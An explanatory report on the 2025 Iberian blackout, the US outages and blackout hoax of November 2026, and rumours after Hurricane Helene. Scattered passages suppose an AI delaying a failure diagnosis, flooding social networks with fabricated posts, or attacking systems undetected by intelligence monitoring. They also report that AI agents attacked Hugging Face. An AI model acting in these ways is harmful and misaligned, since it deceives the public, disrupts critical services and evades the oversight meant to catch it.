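Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called *reactive power*, flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce such a surplus, and generators can absorb it. If a generator that was absorbing it disconnects, the voltage nearby rises, and protective devices may disconnect neighboring power stations too.

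At 12:03, half an hour before the blackout, power flows began to swing back and forth, and the voltage swung with them by up to 30 kilovolts on lines that normally run at 400. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, traces these swings to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz, probably one with a faulty control system. The control room connected more lines and reduced exports. This calmed the swings, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators ordered a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half. They also could not see nearly 700 megawatts of production disappear from installations too small to send them telemetry, such as rooftop solar panels.

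Operators could also absorb reactive power with large coils. They had disconnected some of these when the voltage dipped during the swings, and had to switch them back on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the coils' capacity was in use, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Most solar and wind plants could not make up the difference, because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

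At 12:32:57 generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts in Badajoz followed at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. Together they had been producing power equal to about 8% of Spain's consumption. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Load shedding began automatically in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. A committee set up by the Spanish government concluded that the shedding may have raised the voltage further by taking more load off the lines.

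The committee puts the complete loss of voltage at 12:33:30, six seconds later than Red Eléctrica does. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, reports that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds. The European scale for grid incidents counts an overvoltage only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900, which was all the power they were using at the time.

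### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most large power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can produce any. After a total collapse, the grid can't supply that electricity, so some stations have to start without it, which engineers call a *black start*. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because a battery or small diesel generator can open the water gates, and the water then turns the turbine.

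The station first energizes a nearby line and a few customers, forming an electrical island. Operators then add generators and customers in small blocks, because an island has little inertia. Suppose that 500 megawatts of generators are running, with five seconds of inertia, and operators connect 50 megawatts of customers. Frequency begins to fall at

50 × 50 / (2 × 5 × 500) = 0.5 hertz per second

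If the turbines did not respond, frequency would fall in five seconds to 47.5 hertz, the lowest level that Spanish generators must tolerate. On a grid with 50 gigawatts of generators, the same block would lower frequency a hundred times more slowly. This is why a connection to a working neighboring grid is so useful. A line from France connects customers to much of the European grid, where small blocks barely change the frequency.

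Spain used both methods. Power from France reached the Basque Country at 12:44, and at 13:07 operators reconnected the first customers, a load of 31 megawatts around Irún. Morocco began supplying the south at 13:04, but that connection dropped out and the southern island had to start again. A third large island grew in Catalonia, again with French help, while hydroelectric stations started smaller ones in the north and west. By 14:46 all the nuclear stations had the outside power they needed to run their own equipment safely.

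When two islands are stable, operators can match their frequencies and join them. Operators joined the Spanish islands between 17:49 and 19:53, and supply then grew much faster. The table gives the committee's figures for Spain.

| Time | Load restored (megawatts) | Share of expected demand |
|---|---|---|
| 13:07 | 31 | 0% |
| 16:30 | 1,905 | 8% |
| 18:30 | 3,943 | 16% |
| 20:30 | 9,146 | 35% |
| 22:30 | 12,751 | 48% |
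| 00:00 | 14,074 | 61% |
| 04:00 | 16,552 | 87% |
| 07:00 | 25,794 | 99.95% |

Portugal had a harder start. At 12:35 and 12:43 Spanish time, its grid operator, REN, asked two power stations, Castelo do Bode and Tapada do Outeiro, to make black starts, the trade magazine PAC World reports. Both failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Spain began sending power across the border at 18:36, which sped up the recovery. Portugal had restored its high-voltage grid by 00:22 and Spain by about 04:00, although an eighth of Spanish demand was still without supply at that point.

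### Restoration without a diagnosis

People knew almost immediately that the grid had failed, and they restored it in less than a day. Explaining the failure took much longer.

| Step | Date and Spanish time | Time since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by grid operators | April 28, 12:33 | Seconds |
| First power from France | April 28, 12:44 | 11 minutes |
| High-voltage grid restored in Portugal | April 29, 00:22 | Just under 12 hours |
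| High-voltage grid restored in Spain | April 29, about 04:00 | 15½ hours |
| 99.95% of Spanish demand restored | April 29, 07:00 | 18½ hours |
| Spanish government's diagnosis | June 17, 2025 | 50 days |
| European panel's factual report | October 3, 2025 | 158 days |
| European panel's final report on causes | March 20, 2026 | 326 days |

People outside the control rooms had a less exact picture of the blackout. S&P Global's *Spain, Portugal suffer major power outage; Iberia disconnected from Europe* (2025) reported that day that Red Eléctrica's data showed Spanish consumption falling from around 25 gigawatts to just over 10. Anyone relying on those data alone might have concluded that Spain still had part of its supply.

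Operators could restart the grid without knowing why it had failed because they could test the equipment as they went. They energized a line, checked its voltage and frequency, and connected the next block. The collapse had mostly disconnected equipment without destroying it, so they could switch it back on in stages. They also had restoration plans for a total blackout from any cause.

While the cause was unknown, the same failure could have happened again. Red Eléctrica reduced that risk by running the grid to stricter safety standards from April 30, while the investigation continued. An intruder in the control systems would have been harder to guard against, since anyone who had opened the breakers could open them again. Operators might then have had to isolate the systems or send crews to switch by hand, as in Ukraine in 2015. The Spanish chronology of the restart lists no pause to check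 for intruders.

The committee looked for intruders afterwards. It sent six teams to companies' control centers, and more than 75 people worked on the search. They examined records from up to seven days before the blackout, giving priority to the last 15 minutes. They found no unauthorized access, malicious software or other sign of a cyberattack. Some companies did not collect their records centrally, and others did not collect all the records the teams wanted, so the committee limited its conclusion to the organizations it had examined.

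The European panel also had trouble getting good data. According to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, several Spanish distribution and generation companies caused significant difficulties that put the panel behind its original timetable, though it still published its factual report before the legal deadline. An AI hoping to delay a diagnosis might therefore benefit from companies' ordinary reluctance to share information, without inventing false information itself.

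By 2026 there was wide agreement about the technical causes. A member of the Spanish parliament noted in the Congreso de los Diputados that the ministry, ENTSO-E and the Spanish regulator CNMC had all found several causes that built up and combined. There was still no agreement about who was responsible. The Spanish committee criticized the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for not replacing a power station that had become unavailable the evening before, and some generators for not controlling the voltage as expected. Red Eléctrica put more emphasis on the generators. The European panel declined to assign liability, and CNMC had announced proceedings that could lead to penalties.

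### Invented causes and their correction

With no official explanation, people supplied their own. According to a false statement attributed to REN, extreme temperature changes in inland Spain had set high-voltage lines swinging, through a phenomenon called "induced atmospheric vibration". International news outlets repeated the statement on the afternoon of the blackout, and REN then denied having issued it.

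The statement may have convinced journalists because it sounded technical and named the right company. It also resembled the truth, since the grid had been oscillating before it collapsed. But those oscillations were electrical, and Red Eléctrica traced the first to a solar plant rather than to the weather.

Another fabrication, made to look like a CNN news item, falsely quoted European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as blaming a Russian cyberattack. European Council president António Costa wrote the same day that there was no indication of any cyberattack. The fake CNN item circulated in chat groups, where readers are hard to count, while the false REN statement can be traced through published articles and corrections.

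Officials could not replace either story with the true cause because they did not know it. That afternoon, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said his government had no conclusive information and would not rule out any hypothesis, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Red Eléctrica then provisionally ruled out a cyberattack, human error and a weather-related cause. Spanish leaders publicly rejected the cyberattack explanation on April 29, and the minister in charge of energy, Sara Aagesen, did so again when she presented the government's report in June.

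These early denials held up for the cyberattack and the weather, but less well for human error. According to Global News (2025), the June report attributed the blackout to technical and planning errors. A company that answers a rumor within a day can say it has found no evidence for it so far, but ruling out other causes at the same time is risky, because if one of them turns out to be true, people may also doubt its correct denials.

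The false stories were about what had gone wrong and who was responsible, and they gave the operators no reason to change the order in which they reconnected lines. A cyberattack rumor could have delayed repairs only if someone with authority had believed it and ordered the operators to stop.

### Phones, internet and radio

Daily Sabah's *‘Overvoltage’ triggered major April blackout, Spain says* notes that the blackout cut internet and telephone connections. Mobile phone masts usually have batteries, but many last only a few hours. Home internet stops sooner because the router has no power. People could therefore exchange messages for a while after the power failed, but this became harder as masts shut down and the remaining ones became congested.

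The loss of connectivity limited both rumors and official information. Someone who had received the false CNN item at 13:00 might have had no connection when the denial came out, and so could have gone on believing the item after it had stopped spreading. Residents who lost service also could not tell anyone outside what they were seeing. An AI flooding social networks with fabricated posts would have lost much of its audience in Spain and Portugal within hours, but it could still have reached people abroad, who had fewer genuine posts from the peninsula to compare with the fabricated ones.

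Radio filled part of the gap because stations with generators stayed on the air. People listened on battery-powered sets or in their cars, and sometimes gathered in the street around a single radio. A broadcaster can reach a whole city without the mobile network, and listeners cannot doctor what they hear and forward it. But radio journalists depend on outside reports, and a false company statement that gets past them reaches everyone listening.

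Control centers also had difficulty reaching repair crews in the field, and Red Eléctrica's control center sometimes had difficulty reaching those of the distribution companies. The committee found that poor communication contributed to delays until the companies resolved the problem. In March 2026, CNMC (2026) proposed improvements in other sectors that depend on electricity, in addition to its recommendations for the grid.

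### What slowed the repairs

International observers praised the speed of the restart, but the committee identified several causes of delay. Some power stations that were required to make black starts could not run stably on their own, and joined the grid only after power had reached them from elsewhere. This delayed the first live lines, which the rest of the restart depended on.

Distribution companies also found that they could not operate some substations remotely, even after the high-voltage grid had power again and they had permission to reconnect customers. They had to send crews, and in thinly populated areas the crews had to visit more substations, farther apart, to restore the same load. The communications failures added to these difficulties.

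The committee does not mention rumor in its account of these delays, and ENTSO-E's recommendations on restoration concern black starts, testing, communication and reconnection. The committee did not publish how many hours each problem added, so if a false report had sent one crew to the wrong substation, the delay could have gone unnoticed. But a large effect from rumor would be hard to reconcile with the Spanish timetable, in which supply grew as islands became stable and more power stations came online.

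The effect of rumors on emergency services is harder to judge. Emergency services faced severe difficulties that day, according to the Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, but failed telephones and stalled transport could account for those on their own. To isolate the effect of rumors, researchers would need records of emergency calls that failed to connect, false calls that connected, and ambulance response times.

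The same article counts at least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal who may have died because of the outage. It adds up individual deaths that news reports linked to circumstances such as candle fires and generator fumes. Such a count can include people who would have died anyway, and it can miss people who died after the blackout worsened their illness without anyone noticing the connection. An estimate of excess mortality would compare all deaths in the days after April 28 with the number expected for that time of year, so nobody would have to judge each case. But a difference of a few deaths would be too small to distinguish from normal daily variation in two countries with almost 60 million people.

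## The US outages of November 2026 and the false blackout warnings around them

The rumors in Spain and Portugal followed the blackout, but in the United States, false warnings of a long blackout had been spreading for about two weeks before a series of computer failures in November 2026 seemed to confirm them. Between November 12 and 17, Microsoft's email service, the national air traffic network, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Apple all had serious outages, though the electricity stayed on. The warnings probably sent some people shopping for supplies, but there is no sign that they slowed any repair.

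### What failed and how long the explanations took

The dates and causes in the table come from the organizations themselves, some as collected by the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit and the Ukrainian news site UA.News (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control, and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications.

| Date | Service | Duration | Stated cause | Time to diagnosis |
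|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 12–13 | Microsoft 365 | 23 hours 50 minutes | Dormant software defect, exposed by heavy load | Within 15 hours |
| Nov. 13 | FAA air traffic network | About 4¾ hours | Flood of data during a router installation | Source found in about 4 hours; cause disputed 19 days later |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Not stated | Software bug | Same day |
| Nov. 16 | United Airlines | Not stated | Unspecified technical fault | Not stated |
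| Nov. 17 | Apple | Not stated | Internal update | Same day |
| Nov. 17 | NSA internal network | Not stated | Scheduled maintenance | Not stated |
| Nov. 17 | National Weather Service | About 40 minutes | Scheduled maintenance | Not stated |

The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, also reports outages affecting the hotel chain Marriott, the software company Workday, one region of Amazon's cloud service and Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

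Microsoft's outage lasted longest. The company's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes the outage to a defect in the servers that direct traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect arrived with an update in July and did no harm for more than three months. On November 12, planned maintenance had taken about 14% of the servers' capacity offline, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The lost capacity meant each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic (1 / 0.86 = 1.16). As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others, much as failing power lines overloaded their neighbors in Ohio in 2003. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America had stopped responding.

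El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers took three hours to establish that they were short of working servers and not just facing a surge in traffic. They began to reverse the faulty change on part of the system fifteen hours into the outage, so they must have found the defect by then. Service took almost nine more hours to return because each server needed two restarts with a repair in between. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) also attributes the slow recovery to the search for the defect and the double restarts.

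The delay mattered because the outage disrupted urgent medical referrals in Britain, including some for cancer, and hospitals there canceled some operations. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes an estimate by the Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, that losses were about $7 billion. If the losses built up evenly, each extra hour cost nearly $300 million.

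### Stopping flights before knowing why

On the afternoon of November 13, air traffic controllers started reporting that their radar and radio signals were cutting in and out. The trouble reached 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct planes at high altitude and affected both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

The FAA says the problem began at about 15:30 Eastern Time. According to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*, compiled by ABC, the signals became unstable at 15:36 and the FAA ordered a nationwide *ground stop*, which forbids planes to take off, at 15:54. The order therefore came 18 to 24 minutes after the problem began, depending on which start time is used. CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* puts the announcement at 15:36, about six minutes after the FAA's start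 time. ABC's later time is probably right, because its timeline lists the instability and the order separately and includes the order's text.

The FAA had detected a failure but did not know the cause. Its head, Bryan Bedford, later told Congress that the agency knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy made the decision. Bedford recalled Duffy telling the team, "If you're not 100% that it's safe, do what you need to do."

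All of the roughly 3,500 planes in the air landed safely. Medical, police and military flights could still take off. All other flights waited on the ground, which was expensive and unpleasant but safe.

FirstEnergy's operators faced a similar choice in 2003, when cutting off some customers might have saved the rest of the grid, but they never did. The FAA had the advantage that its controllers could see their screens were unreliable and a single order could stop departures everywhere. Even so, this was only the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

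The FAA lifted the order at 20:15. According to ABC's timeline, the ground stop lasted 4 hours and 21 minutes, and the whole disruption lasted 4 hours and 45 minutes.

### The search for the router

The trouble began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician was replacing an old copper line with fiber-optic cable and installing a new router. The technician worked for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network. Soon afterwards, the network was receiving more than 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 per second, but the FAA's older equipment could not handle it.

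MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the work in El Dorado also appeared to set off problems in Amarillo, Texas, where crews had replaced similar equipment about three weeks earlier. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked both sites from it. As a precaution, technicians then switched off the same broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

When one air traffic center has trouble, the FAA can usually hand its planes to a neighboring center. This time the whole network was affected, so controllers could not work around the fault and had to wait for someone to find it. On November 18 Duffy said that L3Harris took too long to identify and isolate the router, and that the ground stop could have ended sooner if the company had acted faster, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

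It is unclear how much sooner the outage could have ended. Even if L3Harris had found the router at once, technicians would have needed time to block it and confirm that radar and radio were reliable again, so the slow search accounts for only part of the 4 hours and 21 minutes.

Duffy had an interest in blaming the contractor, because his department oversees the FAA and he was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernize air traffic control. But L3Harris partly supported his criticism when it promised to invest in better monitoring and fault detection. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that on December 2 Duffy told senators the contractor's monitoring had been inadequate and the FAA should have supervised it better. He also asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including how it monitored the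 network and responded to the failure.

### Three explanations for one flood of data

Technicians stopped the flood within hours, but nearly three weeks later the people responsible for the network still disagreed about the cause. By November 16, investigators had recreated the failure but had not found its root cause. On November 30, L3Harris announced that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fiber had made the problem worse. When KSL published *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, the FAA had not confirmed this finding.

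Bedford gave Congress a different account the next day. The technician had tried and failed to install the router on October 21. When he returned on November 13, a fault he didn't know about in the main fiber-optic line kept him from configuring the router properly. He forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called "a firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

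On December 2 Duffy blamed L3Harris for configuring the router wrongly and said the router was sound. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the router, said the device had worked as the installer configured it. L3Harris said it had asked the manufacturer for a software update, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said nobody had asked it for one. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports all three explanations.

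In all of these explanations, the installation in El Dorado started the flood, and they may all be partly true. They differ mainly on who was responsible. Duffy said on December 2 that L3Harris had not handed over the network logs, while L3Harris said that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since November 14.

The repair did not depend on settling these disputes, because the technicians only needed to know which sites to block.

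### Counting the canceled flights

Published counts of flights canceled on November 13 range from about 9,100 to about 12,500. The FAA counted 12,462, including 9,082 by major airlines. FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, counted 9,159 according to CBS News and 9,132 according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

FlightAware's figures are within 1% of the FAA's figure for major airlines, most likely because FlightAware counted mainly those airlines' flights. The FAA's total also includes 3,380 flights by smaller operators. The remaining gap could come from counting at different times.

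Early counts also differ because airlines first delayed many flights that they later canceled. At 19:00 FlightAware showed 3,719 cancellations and 10,218 delays. Its count for the whole day showed more than twice as many cancellations and about 7,000 delays.

The lower numbers published on Saturday, 3,374 in the morning and more than 4,500 by 13:00, evidently cover only that day's flights. With Friday's cancellations included, FlightAware's count for the two days is more than 13,600. None of these figures shows exactly how many cancellations the ground stop caused, because airlines cancel some flights every day. The FAA noted that not all of the November 13 cancellations were due to the stop.

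### The blackout hoax

The false warnings began in late October. Some posts predicted three days without power or internet, and others as many as 90. In one version, hackers would launch a worldwide attack on November 17, empty bank accounts and cut off the internet for three months.

That date was tied to a federal test of the emergency alert system scheduled for November 17, the day the rumor peaked. The test lasted about a minute and went out on radio and television. International Business Times UK's *15 Days Until America Goes Dark* reports that posts then warned of an internet shutdown on December 3, which was only the backup date for the same test.

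PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, rated the 90-day version false. It also found a doctored video in which President Donald Trump appeared to announce a blackout. The best available check was whether the White House or a major news organization had published the same announcement. Viewers could not disprove the video by checking whether their power was on, because it described a future blackout.

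The outages made the hoax more believable. Someone who had read in early November that computers would fail on November 17 saw email stop on the 12th, flights stop on the 13th and payments slow on the 16th, before Apple's services failed on the 17th. But the warnings had not named any of these companies or described these faults, and a prediction that vague could have fit almost any week with several large outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the cluster to many organizations patching and upgrading their systems at the same time.

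Like the false messages in Guangxi, the hoax warned of a future blackout. It probably made readers more alert to any outage and more likely to mistake separate outages for a single event, so posts like these would do little to hide a real blackout.

### Complaints about banks that were working

Many people followed the outages on Downdetector, a website that counts users' reports of problems with a service. The site can detect a widespread failure quickly. At the peak on November 12, it recorded 130,000 reports about Outlook, Microsoft's email program. But users report the problems they experience, and they may not know which company is at fault.

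On November 16 a software bug at JPMorgan Chase slowed payments, including those made through Zelle, a service that sends money between customers of different banks. A Bank of America customer whose payment to a Chase customer did not arrive might reasonably report a problem at Bank of America. Reports on Downdetector peaked at about 4,810 for Chase, more than 2,000 for Bank of America and more than 1,000 for Wells Fargo. Bank of America and U.S. Bank said their systems were running normally, and Zelle said it was not down.

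Other coverage cites more than 20,000 reports about Chase by mid-afternoon. That may be a running total, while 4,810 appears to be the highest number at any one time. Neither figure measures how many customers had trouble, since most people never file a report and some file several.

These mistaken reports also inflated the list of failures. International Business Times UK counted 13 affected services, but only nine of the organizations confirmed an outage. The evidence for the other four (Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Gmail) came entirely from Downdetector. Google saw no sign of a widespread Gmail problem.

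A bug at one bank led people to complain in good faith about several others, and anyone who feared an attack on the whole financial system could mistake those complaints for proof. Chase's engineers were less likely to be misled because they could examine their own system. A regulator or journalist with only the public reports would have found it harder to tell what had happened, at least until the other banks responded.

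### The suspicion of AI

Four months earlier, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so people had some reason to ask whether an AI was involved again. Early in its outage, Microsoft posted that the cause was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI."

The suspicion nevertheless reached the cabinet. At 17:00 on November 13, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that there was no sign of a threat to the country. He later told Fox News that he was 98% certain hackers were not involved, but that someone in the technology industry, whom he did not name, had suggested that AI tools might have overwhelmed older systems. Fortune's *Outage*, its page of stories on the subject, lists two headlines from November 17 that went much further. One has Mullin raising the possibility of superintelligence, and the other has the White House starting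 to admit that rogue AI was attacking banks and air travel.

By that day Bedford had called the concerns about AI "completely unfounded", according to the conservative news site Townhall (2026). Duffy also denied that AI had caused the ground stop. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said there had been no cyberattack.

The evidence behind these denials varied. On the day of the ground stop, intelligence agencies searched for communications that might point to an attack and found none. This is useful evidence against an attack by people who plan together or boast afterwards, but weaker evidence against one by an AI acting alone, which might have no reason to discuss its plans anywhere the agencies were listening.

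The technical evidence was stronger. Blocking two sites had stabilized the FAA's network, and investigators had reproduced the failure with the FBI's help. But Duffy was still saying the root cause was unknown, so "completely unfounded" was a confident answer at that stage. Evidence published later supports that answer, because it identifies the technician and the router he or she was changing when the flood began, and shows that the same installation had already failed once.

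Microsoft's denial has similar support. Its engineers traced the outage to a particular defect, and the final report rules out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. For Chase, Apple and United, the public had little more than short company statements. Those statements are plausible, since bugs and bad updates often cause outages, but outsiders could not check them.

### Effects on repairs, public trust and shopping

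There is good evidence that the two longest repairs were slow for technical reasons. Microsoft had to find a hidden defect and restart its servers in batches. L3Harris had to find the source of a flood of data on a network it was not monitoring well enough. The flood that held up the FAA was real data on the FAA's own network, and false posts about a blackout did not make it harder to trace.

The repair also took priority over public communication. Mullin and Duffy started their 19:45 press conference on November 13 more than half an hour late because the FAA was close to lifting the ground stop and they did not want to interrupt the work. The search for signs of an attack ran at the same time as the technicians' search for the fault. A rumor may have taken up a few minutes of somebody's time without anyone recording it, but any larger delay to flights would have to be part of the ground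 stop, which lasted less than four and a half hours and already has a better explanation.

A convincing false claim of responsibility for the failure might have had more effect. Duffy wanted full confidence that flying was safe, so if such a claim had appeared that evening, he might have kept planes on the ground until the agencies had checked it, even with the router already blocked. No such claim is known to have affected the decision.

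Officials and companies also weakened their own credibility. On Friday evening Duffy said no newly upgraded technology was involved in the overload, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?*. The next morning he pointed to the switch from copper to fiber. The FAA could defend the first statement by calling the switch a routine replacement, separate from its larger modernization program, but many listeners would not have known the difference.

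Something similar happened with Microsoft's email. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that no messages had been lost according to early accounts, but the final report showed that some had never reached their recipients. Bounced mail returns to the sender, so it isn't exactly lost, but the recipient might still miss an important message. It is unknown whether any of this made people less willing to believe the denials of a cyberattack. It is also unknown whether the doctored Trump video made people doubt genuine announcements too, which would be an example of the liar's dividend.

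The evidence for panic buying is better. Bloomberg reported that shoppers at the warehouse chain Costco were buying emergency supplies as the posts spread, and Fortune reported in a November 19 headline that the chain was selling out of generators. But the same headline mentioned that Britain and the Pentagon had told people in October to prepare for emergencies, so shoppers could have been responding to that advice, the hoax or the real outages.

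Daily sales figures would help separate these causes. If generator sales had already jumped in early November, the outages could not explain the jump. If sales rose only after November 12, the hoax alone would be a poor explanation, though it might have made the outages more frightening.

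## How rumors affected relief after Hurricane Helene

Relief workers depend on reports from the public more than repair crews do, so false reports could delay them more. Hurricane Helene, which reached western North Carolina in September 2024, is a useful case because false reports were unusually common and the state later commissioned a review of its response. A false alarm emptied a Tennessee town for an afternoon, and threats against federal workers interrupted their door-to-door visits for about two days. Rumors may also have kept some residents from applying for aid. But broken communications, blocked roads and staff shortages delayed relief more clearly than rumors did.

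### Cut off by road and phone

Helene came ashore in Florida on September 26 and flooded the North Carolina mountains the next day. Local reporting from the first weekend, available on the Pulitzer Prizes website, counted 400 closed roads, and the two interstate highways through Asheville were impassable in several places. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *NCDOT Hurricane Helene Response* reports that there were eventually more than 1,400 closures and that more than one million people were without power or running water. The storm killed at least 107 people in the state.

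Floods also destroyed cell towers and fiber-optic lines. According to Inside Towers' *Officials Work to Prevent Future Communication Blackouts After Helene*, about 200,000 residents lost service. Federal regulators reportedly called it the closest the country had ever come to a total communications blackout.

Hemphill (2024), in *Helene Response*, describes a "deluge of 911 calls" in the first several days. These calls came from people who needed help, unlike the false calls that filled the lines in Ukraine in 2015. Some callers reached emergency centers hundreds of miles away, because the network reroutes calls when local centers fail. According to *Domestic Preparedness*, these centers struggled to send the information back to the caller's area. State coordinators had to improvise a way to sort the messages and pass them on by radio or satellite.

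It is hard to say how long communities went unreached, because a town could have helicopters overhead and still have no road. More than a week after the storm, Chimney Rock and Lake Lure still had no water, power, reliable phone service or usable roads, according to *Another hurdle in recovery from Helene* (2024), a New York Times story carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Yet on October 3 an Asheville man who hiked nine miles into Chimney Rock found police there and bulldozers clearing debris. At an October 9 briefing, shown in PBS's *NC Emergency Management and Weather*, the state reported that crews were still searching for people and delivering supplies in rugged terrain.

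The Spokesman-Review's *Helene response hampered by misinformation, conspiracy theories* includes the story of an Asheville man who went to check a rumor that officials were bulldozing bodies under the rubble. People without phones could still find reliable information in the town of Black Mountain, where volunteers put up handwritten signs listing radio stations, open gas stations and places with an internet signal. According to an online rumor, 20 people had died in a trailer park there. A resident had not heard of any deaths and had barely seen social media since the storm.

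### The dam that had not failed

At about 15:00 on September 27, officials in Cocke County, Tennessee, ordered the evacuation of Newport and the surrounding area after receiving reports of a "catastrophic failure" at Walters Dam, also called Waterville Dam, upstream in North Carolina. WUOT (2024) reported that thousands of residents left, and repeated the claim that the dam had failed as fact.

The false report had come through official channels. The National Weather Service (2024) issued a warning at 15:30, citing the dam's operator as its source. It estimated that the flood from a complete failure would reach the village of Hartford in about 30 minutes and downtown Newport in about two and a half hours. County leaders and Tennessee's emergency agency also issued urgent warnings, according to WBIR's *Cocke Co. leaders investigating false report that Walters Dam had failed*. The county later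 promised to investigate how the mistake happened.

By 18:26 the state had confirmation from Duke Energy, the operator, that the dam had not failed, and the Tennessee Emergency Management Agency passed this on in *Flash Report #3 Hurricane Helene* (2024). The false alarm therefore lasted about three and a half hours at most, though people who had already left may have heard the correction later.

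Officials could not safely have spent that long checking, because Hartford would have been underwater within half an hour if the dam had failed. The evacuation may even have helped, since the Pigeon River rose to a record 28 feet and the county was still telling people along it to leave after the report of a dam failure was corrected. In Our Tennessee's *When the Waters Rose*, the county's mayor credits the mistaken report with saving lives. He is defending his own decision, but the river was dangerous even without a dam failure.

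A similar rumor in western North Carolina did more obvious harm. The Spokesman-Review reports that residents shared false information that a dam was about to burst, which led hundreds of people to evacuate unnecessarily and diverted first responders. The newspaper does not name the dam, so this may be a separate rumor or another version of the Walters Dam alarm. It also does not say how long the responders were busy. Dodds (2024) reports that officials did evacuate people below the Lake Lure Dam, so residents had good reason to take such warnings seriously.

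### Two days without door-to-door visits

The pause in federal aid work came two weeks after the storm. On October 11 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had teams helping survivors in 19 counties, according to its *North Carolina Helene Recovery* (2024). They went from house to house or waited at places such as schools and grocery stores, mainly to help people apply for federal money.

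On October 12 the sheriff's office in Rutherford County received a call about a man with an assault rifle who had talked about possibly harming FEMA workers. Early reports mentioned a "truckload of militia". The sheriff's office concluded that the man had acted alone, and he was charged with a misdemeanor, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *FEMA resumes door-to-door visits in North Carolina after threats tied to disinformation* (2024).

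FEMA stopped the home visits and stationed its teams at fixed sites. The threats also affected relief well beyond Rutherford County. Axios' *FEMA makes "operational adjustments" in hurricane response as threats spike* (2024) quotes the sheriff of Ashe County, in the state's northwestern corner, telling residents that FEMA had paused there while it assessed threats made in other counties.

The Associated Press reported that FEMA workers were back in the field on October 14, which makes the pause about two days. It may have lasted longer in some places, since the North Carolina Governor's Office's *Unprecedented Storm Response by Local, Federal and State Resources Continues* (2024), published that day, describes the return to home visits as still to come. FEMA head Deanne Criswell said on October 15 that normal operations had resumed. Government Executive's *'It's heartbreaking'* (2024) reports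 that the agency blamed misinformation for "real-world obstacles" to its work.

False information caused only part of this delay. The armed man was real, and FEMA might have withdrawn its teams even if nobody had mentioned a militia. But rumors probably helped create the danger. People had spread false stories that FEMA was stealing donations and planning to seize land, and a week earlier, one post on X calling for a militia against the agency had more than half a million views.

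A rumor about the pause then claimed that FEMA had left the affected areas. FEMA's *Rumor*, a page on the agency's website, says survivors could still meet its teams at the fixed sites. The pause had little effect on people who could travel to one. Home visits matter more for people who are ill, have no car or live behind a damaged road. FEMA has not published how many of them waited longer.

### Aid that people may never have requested

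Some people may have lost much more than two days because they never applied for aid. False claims that nobody could receive more than $750, or that accepting federal money could cost people their land, gave residents a reason not to apply. Governor Roy Cooper said officials might never know how many people decided against applying because of bad information.

Many others did apply. By October 6, FEMA had approved $30 million in housing and other assistance in North Carolina and was housing nearly 1,700 people in hotels. Those figures cannot show how many more people would have applied without the rumors. To study that, researchers could compare households with similar damage and insurance, and ask those that didn't apply what they had heard about the program. They would also have to account for an older distrust of government in the region, which would have kept some people from applying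 even without the rumors.

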